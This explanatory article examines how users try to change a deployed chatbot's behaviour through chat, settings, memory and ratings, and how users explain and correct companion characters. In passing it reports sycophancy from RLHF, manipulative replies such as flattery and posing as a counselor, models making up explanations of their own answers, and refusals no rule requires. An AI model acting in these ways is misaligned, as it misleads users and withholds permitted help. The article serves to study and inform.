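# Can end users steer a deployed model's values, and should they?

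## What a user can change in a deployed model

A deployed model is a trained AI model that its developer has released to the public, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its end users are the people who talk to it or rely on it. They often reach it through an operator, a business or person who builds a product on the model, such as a companion app or a homework tutor, and sets the model's standing instructions.

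Users often dislike how a model treats them, or what it seems to care about, and try to change it. They argue with it, ask for another answer, rewrite its character, save instructions, correct what it remembers about them or press the thumbs-down button. Steering is any such attempt to change a model's expressed values after release. Expressed values are the priorities a model shows in its replies, whether or not anything underlies them. Nearly all steering works by changing the text the model reads. The exception is material the developer collects for further training, especially ratings, which can help change the model itself, slowly and for all users.

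### Weights and context

A language model is a mathematical function with many billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. To set the weights, the developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Further training on example conversations and on judgments of the model's replies turns the text predictor into an assistant with a recognizable manner. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. Millions of people use the same weights, and nothing they type during a chat changes them.

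What they type does change the context, which is all the text the model reads before it replies. The context usually opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of the conversation. It also holds whatever the product inserts from stored memory, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. From all this the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, more or less at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Write θ for the weights, c for the context and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the reply:

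P(reply | c) = P_θ(y₁ | c) × P_θ(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P_θ(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The developer controls the weights θ, and the user controls part of the context c. The same weights can therefore produce a blunt reply for one person and a gentle one for another. The user's effect lasts only while the relevant text stays in c. A very long conversation can exceed what the model can read at once. The product then has to drop or shorten the oldest parts, and a correction from the first ten minutes may be lost.

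Much of an assistant's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard version, people read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer then adjusts the assistant's weights to raise the average score of its replies, minus a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Without the penalty, the assistant tends to produce strange text that scores well. RLHF strengthens whatever raters approve of, and people often approve of agreement, so it is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy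 or the user's interest.

### What people mean by a model's values

A complaint about a model's values may be based on a single reply, which is weak evidence because the software samples each reply. If a model gives a dismissive answer one time in twenty, it will look callous to the person who gets that answer and fine to the other nineteen.

A user may instead object to the model's character, the manner it keeps up through one conversation or many. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's personalities lists a Default and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to the page, the choice guides only how ChatGPT communicates and doesn't change its abilities or safety rules. The page's examples mostly support this. Asked whether ants farm fungi, all seven versions answer yes, in different voices. Style and values are harder to separate when the question is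 personal. When a user wonders whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, Friendly replies "Probably" and goes on to reassure them, while Efficient replies that without more data "you cannot conclude anything." The two replies express slightly different values, with Friendly putting comfort first and Efficient putting caution about evidence first, even though OpenAI describes the setting as style and tone.

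Finally, people may mean a disposition in the weights, a tendency that shows up across many contexts, such as refusing to help with weapons or giving way when a user pushes back. A single chat isn't enough to identify a disposition, because any one reply could depend more on its context. A user can write a context that elicits or suppresses a disposition, but this doesn't change the weights, so a suppressed disposition returns once that text is removed.

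### The means and their reach

| Means | What it changes | Who is affected | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing in the chat | Adds text to the context | This chat | Starting a new chat |
| Regenerating a reply | Takes another sample from the same context | This reply | Switching back to the earlier version, where the product keeps it |
| Editing a message or reply | Replaces text in the context | This chat, from that point on | Editing it again, or a new chat |
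| Character settings | Change standing instructions about manner | The whole account, or every chat with that character | Choosing the default, or rewriting the character |
| Custom instructions | Put the user's standing text into each chat | The whole account, or one project | Deleting the text and starting a new chat |
| Stored memory | Puts saved or inferred details into chats | The whole account, or one project | Deleting the entry and the sources behind it |
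| Ratings | Send the conversation to the developer, who may train on it | Everyone who uses a later model, if anything changes | Nothing the user can do |

A user can influence a model's replies by arguing with it, without using a settings menu. The user's objection becomes part of the context from which the model computes its next reply. If the model apologizes and promises to be gentler from now on, that promise joins the context too. It can influence later replies in the same chat, but a new chat starts without it unless a memory feature has copied it over. Removing something from the context is harder than adding it. Google's help page on Personal Intelligence, a feature that personalizes Gemini from a person's other Google apps, warns that if a user switches the feature off partway through a chat, the earlier parts of that chat remain available as context.

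Regenerating a reply samples a new response from the same context. In Gemini, users can regenerate only the most recent response and can use arrows to move between versions, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. A better second answer shows little more than that the model could have given it the first time.

Users can also steer a model by editing the conversation. In many chat products, a user can rewrite one of their earlier messages, and the model answers the new wording as if the old one had never been sent. Some companion apps and developer tools let users rewrite the model's replies too. The model treats an altered reply as its own and tends to continue in the same way. Editing has an advantage over arguing with the model because it removes the offending reply from the context, whereas arguing leaves it there and adds several more paragraphs on the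 same subject.

A new ChatGPT personality applies to all of a user's chats, including existing ones. This suggests that the setting works through the context, since developers don't retrain the model each time a user changes a setting. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes finer controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to More, Default or Less. Choosing Less for warmth is supposed to make a reply's emotional tone more neutral without making the reply shorter or less complete. A personality doesn't affect everything the model writes. For example, a user who selects Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs still gets plain code.

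Claude has styles, which govern how it formats and delivers its answers. Gemini has had Gems, versions of the assistant that a user names and can give instructions and files, according to Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps*. Google is replacing them. Android Authority's *Worried about losing Gemini Gems?* (2026) reported in September that code in the Google app pointed to a full shutdown on November 17, and that existing Gems might convert automatically into a newer feature called skills. Google's help index also lists an article on the transition. A character that a user has built therefore depends on the product as well as the model.

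Custom instructions are the most direct of the lasting controls, because the user writes the text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on most others. It also directs programmers who want a similar effect to the system message, which holds an operator's standing instructions. This suggests that custom instructions work in a similar way. Claude has an account-wide box called "Instructions for Claude" and separate instructions for each project, a folder of related chats. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* says that project instructions apply only to chats within that project. Gemini's equivalent is "Instructions for Gemini", or "Saved info" in some regions. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes examples of modest requests, such as always suggesting vegetarian recipes.

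OpenAI's page contradicts itself about when a change takes effect. The opening section says updates apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, but the list of questions says they apply only to future conversations. A new chat is the better place to test a new instruction, because even if the instruction applies to an old chat, the context still contains replies written without it.

Memory differs from instructions in that the user may never have written it. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?*, relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones." Memory therefore also works through the context and doesn't change the weights. But users don't see this happen, and someone who once mentioned a bad week may find the assistant oddly careful with them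 a month later. To help users trace this, a list of sources may appear below a reply, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, though the list may leave out some of the factors that shaped the reply. Google concedes that Gemini sometimes displays its "saved info" label by mistake.

Removing a memory can take several steps. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but doesn't delete the source information. Deleting a chat can leave behind a saved memory made from it, so a thorough user has to delete both, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for the same information. Claude keeps its memories as a list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete. These entries also remain after the original conversation is deleted, as Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. Pausing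 Claude's memory keeps the entries but stops Claude from using them, while resetting it erases them permanently. By default, Claude stores nothing about sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics, so a correction that depends on such information won't carry over unless the user has turned on the setting that allows Claude to store it. For Gemini, by contrast, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop drawing on it. If the same information is also in a connected app, they have to disconnect the app as well.

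All three products have a temporary or incognito chat that adds nothing to memory. In ChatGPT, the user must decide before the first message whether a temporary chat can use existing memories and instructions. A temporary chat with personalization off is the closest an ordinary user can get to using the model without their own accumulated text, although the model still receives the developer's instructions.

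Unlike the methods above, a thumbs-down sends material to the developer and does not change the reply, the chat or the account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. Google attaches the conversation too. If the user has turned activity storage off, a rating still sends Google up to the last 24 hours of chats. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* says that specially trained teams review feedback and that Google keeps it for up to three years.

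None of these companies promises that a given rating will change anything. If a rating does have an effect, it appears in a later version of the model and reaches people who never saw the original conversation. At Google, human reviewers also read a subset of chats, assess the responses and suggest better ones, and Google uses those suggestions to improve its models. The model then learns a reviewer's idea of a good answer, which the user may not share. Training on users' ratings has also caused other problems, of which sycophancy is the best known.

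A user's conversations can also become training data without the user rating anything. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that training on conversations is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, under a setting separate from memory. Anthropic trains on ordinary consumer chats if the user has allowed it, and can also use chats it has flagged for safety review. With training on, a user who objects to how ChatGPT behaves may affect both that chat and a future model. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations in products built on its API, and a thumbs-down in such a product goes to whoever runs it.

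### Whose instruction wins

A user's text shares the context with text from other people, and the two can conflict. OpenAI ranks which instructions take priority in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models ought to behave. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer and user. Root and system are for OpenAI's own firmest rules, and "developer" means the operator, the business or person building on the model.

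OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. Some are hard rules that no operator or user can override, such as the safety rule against helping someone make a bomb. Many others are defaults, which hold until someone with enough authority asks for something else. For example, the default against abusing the user ranks low enough that a user who asks for a comic roast of themselves should generally get one. OpenAI (2025) wants the model to obey both operators and users outside the prohibited categories.

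A user's instruction can fail because it conflicts with a hard rule or with the operator's instructions. Suppose the system prompt of a homework tutor tells the model to give hints and never a full solution. If a student demands the full solution, the model refuses even though the request is harmless, because the operator's instructions take priority over the student's. The student usually can't see the system prompt, and may well conclude that the model is stubborn or has a low opinion of them.

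A user's own instructions can conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an essay on the February 2025 version, explains that within one level of authority, explicit instructions override implicit ones, and after that, later instructions override earlier ones. If a user's custom instructions demand bluntness but they then ask for some gentleness today, the model should be gentle. Similarly, a saved memory that the user prefers serious, professional answers can mute the Quirky personality they chose from the personality menu, and a user who has forgotten the memory will think the menu is broken. Text in a web page or pasted document ranks below all of these, and by default the model should not follow instructions in it.

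The model learns to follow this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism guarantees that it will. Instructions from every level reach the model as text in one context, labeled by source, and training gives it a strong but imperfect tendency to favor the higher-ranking ones. Persistent users sometimes persuade a model to break an operator's rule, and models sometimes refuse requests that no rule forbids.

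## Working out why the model answered as it did

The student with the homework tutor has to guess why it won't give a full solution, and what they do next depends on the guess. If they think the model is stubborn, they argue with it. If they think they asked badly, they reword the question. If they suspect the tutoring company has ruled out full solutions, they give up or look elsewhere.

Cognitive scientists call this kind of guess a folk theory. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for the intuitive, informal theories people develop to explain what a technological system does. DeVito (2021) adds that people build these theories socially and rely on them when deciding how to act on a platform.

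### Folk theories of social media feeds

Much of the research began with feeds, where software chooses which posts each person sees. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The interviewers asked each person to imagine that a friend had shared a public post and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Of the participants, 62.5% didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed. When these people missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Participants also often thought they were missing posts because a friend had chosen to exclude them.

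The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to the posts Facebook's filter had shown them. Those who hadn't known about the filter were surprised and angry, but most participants were content with their feeds by the end of the session. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control.

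Once people know that an algorithm exists, they start to theorize about it. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of the feed, and recorded ten folk theories. Interviews with so few people can't show whether a theory is widespread. In a larger study, *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, used answers from another 1,547 to group the metaphors into underlying theories, and repeated the grouping with 1,597 more.

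To find out where the theories come from, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about the platform they posted on most, which was Facebook for 12 of them, Instagram for 10 and Twitter for 6. Each participant arranged cards to show what they thought decided who saw their posts, then explained the position of every card. Most theories combined several sources, some from using the platform and some from outside it, and people differed in how readily they revised their theories. DeVito and colleagues consider a theory "good enough" for someone if it helps them reach their goal, whether or not it is correct.

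People whose posts disappear have more at stake. *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit* (Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 24 people from racial, ethnic, gender and sexual minorities, all of whom had lost posts or an account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Many of their theories were about why a platform had removed something that broke none of its published rules. Some participants changed their wording to get past automated filters, while others used the platform less or left. Mayworm and colleagues argue that platforms should treat such theories as reports of possible faults. That seems sensible, since someone who has lost five posts may notice a pattern that the platform's staff haven't. But the researchers recruited only people who disputed their removals, so the interviews can't show how often the theories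 were right. Volunteer moderators have a similar problem when they try to work out what an automated tool will remove.

### Explaining a chatbot

Unlike a feed, which selects other people's posts, a chatbot addresses users directly, often in the first person, so they are tempted to explain its replies by its motives. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. People with a computer science background or a lot of chatbot experience treated strange replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord, which they found uncanny and which made them more afraid of AI in general. Users of companion apps have other theories, in which the character is a machine, a baby or a cosplayer.

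In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how people explain manipulative replies. They interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 and took each through 11 short scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario included a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same message. In one, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel spiritually awake. The manipulative reply congratulates them, and the neutral one suggests talking to a doctor. The researchers didn't tell participants beforehand that one of the replies was manipulative.

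Of the 34 participants, 31 objected to unrequested product recommendations, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery. The overall recognition rate is unclear. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognized the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (82.9%), but also that the average participant recognized about 7.5 of the 11 (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the problem.

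Who participants blamed depended on the scenario. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counselor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it supported an answer with academic references that looked made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. Participants who saw the behavior as deceptive tended to suspect a deliberate design choice and blame the company. Those who thought it was normal for a chatbot more often blamed the model or the user. Some said the model was trying to persuade them, and others said it was only predicting text. Some denied that it had an inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed.

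These explanations also affected what participants thought they could do. One planned to tell the assistant that they didn't want to buy anything. Another, annoyed by a politically slanted answer, said that users can't change the model, only stop using it. Both could be right, because an instruction against advertising enters the context and may well work, while a slant that comes from training will return in the next chat. Since the participants were judging invented conversations, the study shows that explanation and blame are correlated, but not that a better explanation would have changed the blame.

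Regular users often have more than one explanation for a model's answer at a time. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used language models. All but one described models making things up, and 25 had lost some of their trust. They kept going through what Viana and colleagues describe as a cycle, in which a failure reveals a risk, and the user finds a way to reduce it, then justifies living with the remaining risk until the next failure. To reduce the risk, 32 rephrased their prompts and 31 checked answers elsewhere. The most common justification, given by 33, was that they used the model only for suitable tasks.

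Twenty of the students switched between seeing the model as a tool and seeing it as something like a person. One doctoral student called it a mathematical framework that nobody could trust, but also thanked it, referred to it as "he" and felt bad about being rude to it. Viana and colleagues think that seeing the model as a tool kept this student's expectations realistic, while seeing it as something like a person made all the correcting easier to bear. They also cite earlier research on forgiveness that found people excuse a machine's errors more readily if they think of it as a social actor that can make mistakes. They infer that such people can tolerate evidence that would otherwise make them reconsider how reliable the machine is. The interviews fit this idea but don't test it. If it is true, it hinders correction, because a user who has forgiven a fault has little reason to look for its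 cause.

### When people can predict an algorithm

Interviews show what people believe about an algorithm, but checking whether they are right requires an algorithm whose workings are known. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) built 25 such algorithms, each with a different rule for ranking political posts, and assigned about 50 people to each, 1,250 in all. Participants first looked at a ranked feed without an explanation of the rule. They then practiced predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback after each answer. Finally, they made predictions without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

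Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind it comes to mind easily. The number of likes does, because every post displays it. The proportion of commas doesn't.
- **Compact:** people can treat it as a single idea. "Engagement" passes, even though it covers likes, replies and views. One algorithm failed by putting the best-written posts first among popular posts and the worst-written first among the rest.
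- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Adding random noise to the like counts breaks this condition. "Aligned" here has nothing to do with whether an AI system shares human values.

Participants' predictions were correct 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other twenty. The two groups didn't overlap. Accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable of the five and 61.6% for the most predictable of the twenty. Meeting only one or two conditions gave no statistically significant advantage. Greater complexity didn't make the algorithms harder to predict. People did well when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality, but did little better than chance when the algorithm just counted words like "I" and "me".

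Even so, only 133 participants, or 11%, described their algorithm correctly or almost correctly. When the rule had nothing to do with engagement, 44% still thought it did. Participants with a completely wrong theory averaged 55%, but a few did very well. One scored 87% by always putting the shorter post first. The real rule combined likes, retweets and views, but length happened to correlate with its ranking of these posts.

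After the practice questions disproved their first idea, more than 50 people added factors to it, usually without saying how the factors combined. A theory such as "something to do with views, retweets and the date" is almost useless for prediction but very hard to disprove. Chatbot users can easily end up with the same sort of theory, for instance that the model is "moody".

Popowski and colleagues tested fixed rules that treated everyone alike, and a chatbot is a harder case. Its user can't see the system prompt, so one likely cause of a reply isn't available. A reply that depends on training, a role and forty earlier messages isn't compact. Random sampling and disagreement about what counts as rude both weaken the alignment. A narrow habit can still be predictable. Without knowing anything about neural networks, a user can learn that a model always refuses questions about making weapons.

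### Misconceptions that lead to the wrong correction

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists beliefs that are partly true but misleading. Experts can hold these folk beliefs too, since "folk" describes the kind of explanation rather than the person giving it. Two of the six, that models are mere autocomplete and that they only repeat memorized text, have little bearing on correction, but the other four affect it directly. The article is an argument rather than a survey, so it doesn't establish how many users hold each belief.

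The most practical of the four is about memory. Some people think a chatbot learns from everything they tell it, and others think it forgets everything. Lin responds by distinguishing the weights, the context and stored memory. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of users believed memory lasts only as long as one chat. When the model got stuck on a flawed instruction, these users opened a new chat to reset it.

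But a new chat may not be blank. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes prompt templates for a research system with memory. Each combines the system's instructions, the user's custom instructions and the 20 stored memories most similar to the user's question. One template instructs the model to use memories only where they are relevant, and a more aggressive one instructs it to refer to relevant memories explicitly. In a product that works this way, repeating a sensitive question in a new chat is likely to bring back the same memories, while asking about a neutral subject may make the chat seem unaffected by memory.

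Training in good behavior changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and there is no neutral model underneath. A user who mistakes this training for a removable filter may spend hours looking for the phrase that takes it off. Separate filters do exist as well. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its political censorship is partly in the weights and partly in software on the company's servers that can interrupt or overwrite a reply. Arguing with the model doesn't change that software. Outside groups have removed much of the censorship from the weights by further training or editing, but someone using the official app can't do that.

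Lin also rejects the idea that models can only produce the average of the internet. Bland replies usually reflect product choices, such as cautious default instructions and settings that favor the most likely words. Users who think blandness is inevitable won't try instructions that might fix it.

The last of the four has two opposite forms, the belief that models think like people and the belief that they understand nothing. Users who think models are like people may mistake a polite apology for a resolution to improve, and so not check whether the next chat is any better. Those who think models understand nothing may be less inclined to explain what was wrong, even though a model can often make good use of an explanation in its context.

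### Four causes and what each predicts

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have failed an exam, and it sneers at them. Training may have given the model weights that make sneering likely in many contexts. The instructions or role may call for it, for example if an operator has written a sarcastic character or a stored memory records that the user enjoys teasing. The earlier conversation may have set the pattern, if the user and the model have been trading insults for an hour. Or the provider may have updated the model or its standing instructions, so an assistant that was kind last week no longer is.

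The predictions below follow from how these products assemble a model's context, and not from an experiment on users.

| Cause | Regenerating the reply | Opening a fresh chat | Changing the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The sneer returns about as often as before | It returns, even with memory and personalization off | A new instruction may suppress it until the user removes that instruction |
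| Instructions or role | It returns | It returns wherever the same instructions, role or memory apply | It stops when the user removes the text responsible, if the user can reach it |
| Earlier conversation | It returns while the conversation stays the same | It stops, unless memory has carried something over | A new instruction has to compete with the old messages |
| Provider's update | It returns | It returns, even with questions that used to get a kind reply | A new instruction may suppress it; an older version of the model, if available, may not do it |

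Users can't distinguish these causes by regenerating the reply, because all of them remain in place. Regenerating can show whether the sneer was a fluke, but only after several attempts. If the model sneers with probability p, the chance that k new replies are all kind is (1 − p)ᵏ. If it sneers one time in five, three new replies will all be kind 51% of the time.

A fresh chat is more informative, especially if the user tests in two steps. The user first asks the same question in an ordinary new chat without changing any settings. If the sneer is gone, the earlier conversation probably caused it. If it is still there, the user asks again in a temporary chat with personalization off. If the sneer disappears then, it probably came from the user's saved instructions or memories; otherwise it comes from training, an update, or instructions the user can't see. Going straight to the temporary chat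 would remove the conversation and the saved text together, so a kind reply wouldn't show which of them mattered. In a companion app, the user also has to try another character, because a new chat with the same character keeps the role.

Removing text from the settings gives better evidence of why the model sneered than adding text does. If the user deletes a memory about teasing and the sneering stops, that memory probably contributed. If the sneering stops after the user adds "be kind", the old settings weren't necessarily at fault, because the new instruction may be suppressing a habit from training.

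To identify an update, the user needs a record from before it. An update changes the weights or the developer's instructions, so a single chat can't show whether the model's behavior comes from a recent change to these or was there all along. An old chat in which the same question got a kind reply is useful evidence, as are complaints from other users that began on the same day. Without such a record, the user has to rely on their memory of how the assistant used to be.

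Many users will ask the model why it sneered. Its answer comes from the same weights and context as any other reply. The answer may point to a real instruction in the context, which is worth following up, but the model may also have invented the explanation. Shi and colleagues note that language models can make up detailed justifications, and they count confident but unsupported explanations as a form of manipulation.

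Causes can also combine. The sneer may occur only when a sarcastic role is combined with an hour of insults, so removing either would stop it. A user who corrects the sneer by removing one has then identified that cause but left the other in place. To be confident of any of these results, a user needs to test repeatedly before and after the change.

### Whether a false theory can still help

A false theory can lead to the right action. Someone who believes that chatbots never remember anything between chats is wrong about many current products, but opening a new chat will still fix a problem that came from the conversation. If the product has saved the offending detail, a new chat won't help, and the user's belief gives them no reason to check the memory settings. A user who thinks they have hurt the model's feelings may patiently explain what they meant and what they want instead. The reply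 may well improve, because the context now contains a clearer request.

Such theories work only as long as some coincidence holds. The participant in Popowski and colleagues' study who preferred shorter posts might have done badly with a different set of posts. A chatbot user's rule of thumb can fail in the same way after an update or a switch to another app, and the user won't know why.

A user who acts on a false theory can also fix the problem but lose more than necessary. Eslami and colleagues mention Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures. In fact, the pictures kept appearing because other users liked them. Blocking removed the pictures, but also everything else those friends posted. A chatbot user who wipes an account's whole memory to stop one unwelcome remark makes a similar mistake.

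Satisfaction is also not a reliable sign that a correction has worked. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) cites an experiment in which people felt more satisfied with a newsfeed after researchers gave them controls that did nothing. A chatbot's apology could easily have the same effect.

More information about a system doesn't always help users understand how it works. Springer and Whittaker built a tool that rated the mood of a person's writing, and had 100 people try two versions. One gave only an overall rating, and the other also colored each word by its effect on that rating. Users expected the detailed version to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the coloring distracted them and undermined the simple rules they had formed about how the tool worked. After a second study, Springer and Whittaker recommended starting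 with a simplified explanation.

A simple explanation of an answer is enough for a chatbot user if it correctly identifies whether the cause is in the current chat, in the saved text or hidden instructions around it, or in the weights that all users share. The user can then choose a sensible correction even if they are wrong about nearly everything else. Without knowing where the cause is, they may spend a long time arguing with the model about a sentence in its memory that they could have deleted.

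## Correcting a companion character

Users of companion apps do a lot of this arguing. Apps such as Character.AI, Replika and the Chinese app Xingye offer characters to befriend, date or act out stories with, and some people talk to the same one for months. Users can often create their own character by writing its personality, backstory, opening lines and sample dialogue, and then publish it for others to chat with. When a character expresses contempt for women or poor people, many users try to correct it rather than delete it and start again with another, because they have grown attached to it by then.

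In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave that name to the process in which users notice outputs they find harmful, challenge them and try to correct them so that the model fits their values. The researchers gathered 77 complaints about companions from Reddit, TikTok and five Chinese platforms, then interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and had tried to address the problem. All 20 had used companion apps for at least five hours a week for more than six months. During the interview, each person thought aloud while trying to correct the companion that had offended them. They then looked for another companion likely to say something discriminatory and tried to correct that one too.

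The study did not measure the companions' replies before and after a correction, so it shows only how well users thought the correction had worked, mostly over a short time. It also leaves out users who deleted the app after the companion first insulted them. The study is useful for learning what persistent users try, but it is poor evidence of how often they succeed.

### What users objected to

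Fan and colleagues sorted the statements into six kinds. Misogyny came up in 48 of the 77 posts and in all 20 interviews. In one case, a user asked a character to listen, and it replied that it didn't have to because she was just a woman. Bias against LGBTQ+ people came up in 30 posts, for example when a character misgendered a trans user. The other four kinds were:

- appearance bias, as when characters started out friendly and became insulting once the user played someone chubby
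- ableism, as when a character threw a disabled user's crutches out of the window during an argument
- racism, as when a character told a user born in India that its dealings with Indians had not gone well
- socioeconomic bias, as when a character rejected a suitor for being poor, then declared its love after the suitor wrote that years had passed and they were now a billionaire

The researchers chose posts that described an incident clearly and drew a lot of discussion, so the numbers don't show how common each kind is.

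Many of these statements occurred inside a story, which makes them harder to judge. One participant didn't mind some prejudice from a character written as a playboy, and thought it suited the part. Another, chatting with a patriarchal character from Chinese history, wasn't sure whether to teach an ancient man about gender equality. A sentence that is a fault in one chat can suit the character in another, and the model has only the text in its context to distinguish the two cases.

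### Machine, baby or cosplayer

Participants had three theories of why a companion said prejudiced things, and most held more than one. Seventeen of the 20 saw it as a machine, whose prejudice came from its training data, its design or its developers. One participant blamed the amount of pick-up artists' advice in the training data. All 20 saw it as a baby, which learns from whoever talks to it, including bad influences. Eleven saw it as a cosplayer, which plays a character without understanding it, so the prejudice belongs to the character.

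Each theory is partly right, since training, the conversation and the role can each cause a character's behavior. The baby theory is less accurate about other people's influence, because one user's chat could affect strangers only if the company trained on it. One participant worried that users who made characters say harassing things were corrupting them for everyone, and that the next person to chat might hear the same.

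Fan and colleagues pair the machine theory with technical fixes, the baby theory with argument, and the cosplayer theory with changes to the character. They caution that people's choices don't always follow their theories, but in their sample the match is almost perfect. The 17 participants they list as seeing the companion as a machine are the same 17 they list as using a technical fix. All 20 participants saw it as a baby and argued with it. The ten people named as changing the character or stepping outside it were all among the eleven who saw it as a cosplayer. The match may be this close because theories guide action very strongly, or because the researchers, who coded the same interviews for both, inferred some of the theories from what people did.

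### Erasing, rewriting and rating

Six participants used a backtrack button, which deletes the conversation from a chosen point onward, and six regenerated the companion's reply or rewrote it themselves. One person did both. Backtracking removes the offending text from the context, so it should work well when the conversation caused the problem. One participant found that a companion's personality sometimes improved afterwards. Others said the effect soon faded and they had to backtrack again. Backtracking doesn't change the role or the training, so this would be expected if the remark came from either.

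Backtracking could also erase part of the relationship a user was trying to save, a problem that doesn't arise with a homework tutor. Some participants saw the conversation itself as the relationship. One, who usually talked to a companion for about three months at a stretch, said that erasing the conversation would also erase the happy memories and the bond. Another asked whether anyone would make their boyfriend forget several months over one infuriating remark.

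Users took a gentler approach when they rewrote the offensive reply as a polite one or an apology. One explained that the companion gradually imitates a good example, which is roughly right, at least within the same chat. Users who only regenerated the reply were relying on luck. One would regenerate it several times to give the companion a chance to correct itself, and felt disappointed if every version was discriminatory.

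Nine participants gave low ratings, often with detailed reasons. One did so because they thought others would benefit if good users kept improving the companion. Another thought that a single low rating might do little but that several could reduce offensive replies. Neither could check whether their ratings changed the shared model.

### Reasoning, gentleness and anger

The most common strategy, used by eleven participants, was to reason with the companion or preach to it. One compared explaining why a remark was wrong to teaching a naughty child. Another said that a companion usually argues at first but gradually comes to agree completely, unlike some stubborn people. A third found that the correction lasted a long time if the user was patient.

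Participants generally thought that reasoning and gentle persuasion worked better in the long run than technical fixes. One plausible reason is that a patient explanation adds a lot of text supporting the user's view to the context, where it can influence replies for as long as it stays there. But a model that tends to agree with its user would also give way until it agreed completely, and the interviews don't provide enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

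Six participants relied on gentleness. They thought of companions as mirrors and expected kind messages to produce kind replies. One guessed that the character's introduction and opening lines initially determined about 80% of its personality and the conversation 20%, and that enough gentle talk reversed the proportions. The same participant noticed that the character became discriminatory again when approached from a new account. This is one of the study's more useful observations because it amounts to a fresh-chat test. It suggests that the improvement was in the text attached to the old account, not in the character's description or the model's weights.

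Seven participants expressed anger, usually to get an apology. One argued with a companion for an hour. Two others, whom Fan and colleagues don't count among the seven, argued for several hours without changing anything and were left distressed. One of them had called the companion a male chauvinist and told it not to look down on people, and was mentally and physically exhausted afterwards. Another participant lost their temper and got the change they wanted, but still felt indignant. Anger is also unlikely to work because it fills the context with a quarrel, which the model is then likely to continue.

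### Changing the part

Eight participants edited the character's settings, meaning its personality traits, backstory or sample dialogue. One looked for words in the description that might invite prejudice and changed the character to, for example, an independent woman or a gentleman. Another added lines about being polite and respecting women, and found discriminatory remarks less likely afterwards. But one participant pointed out that in an old chat, a companion may keep repeating discriminatory remarks it made before the edit.

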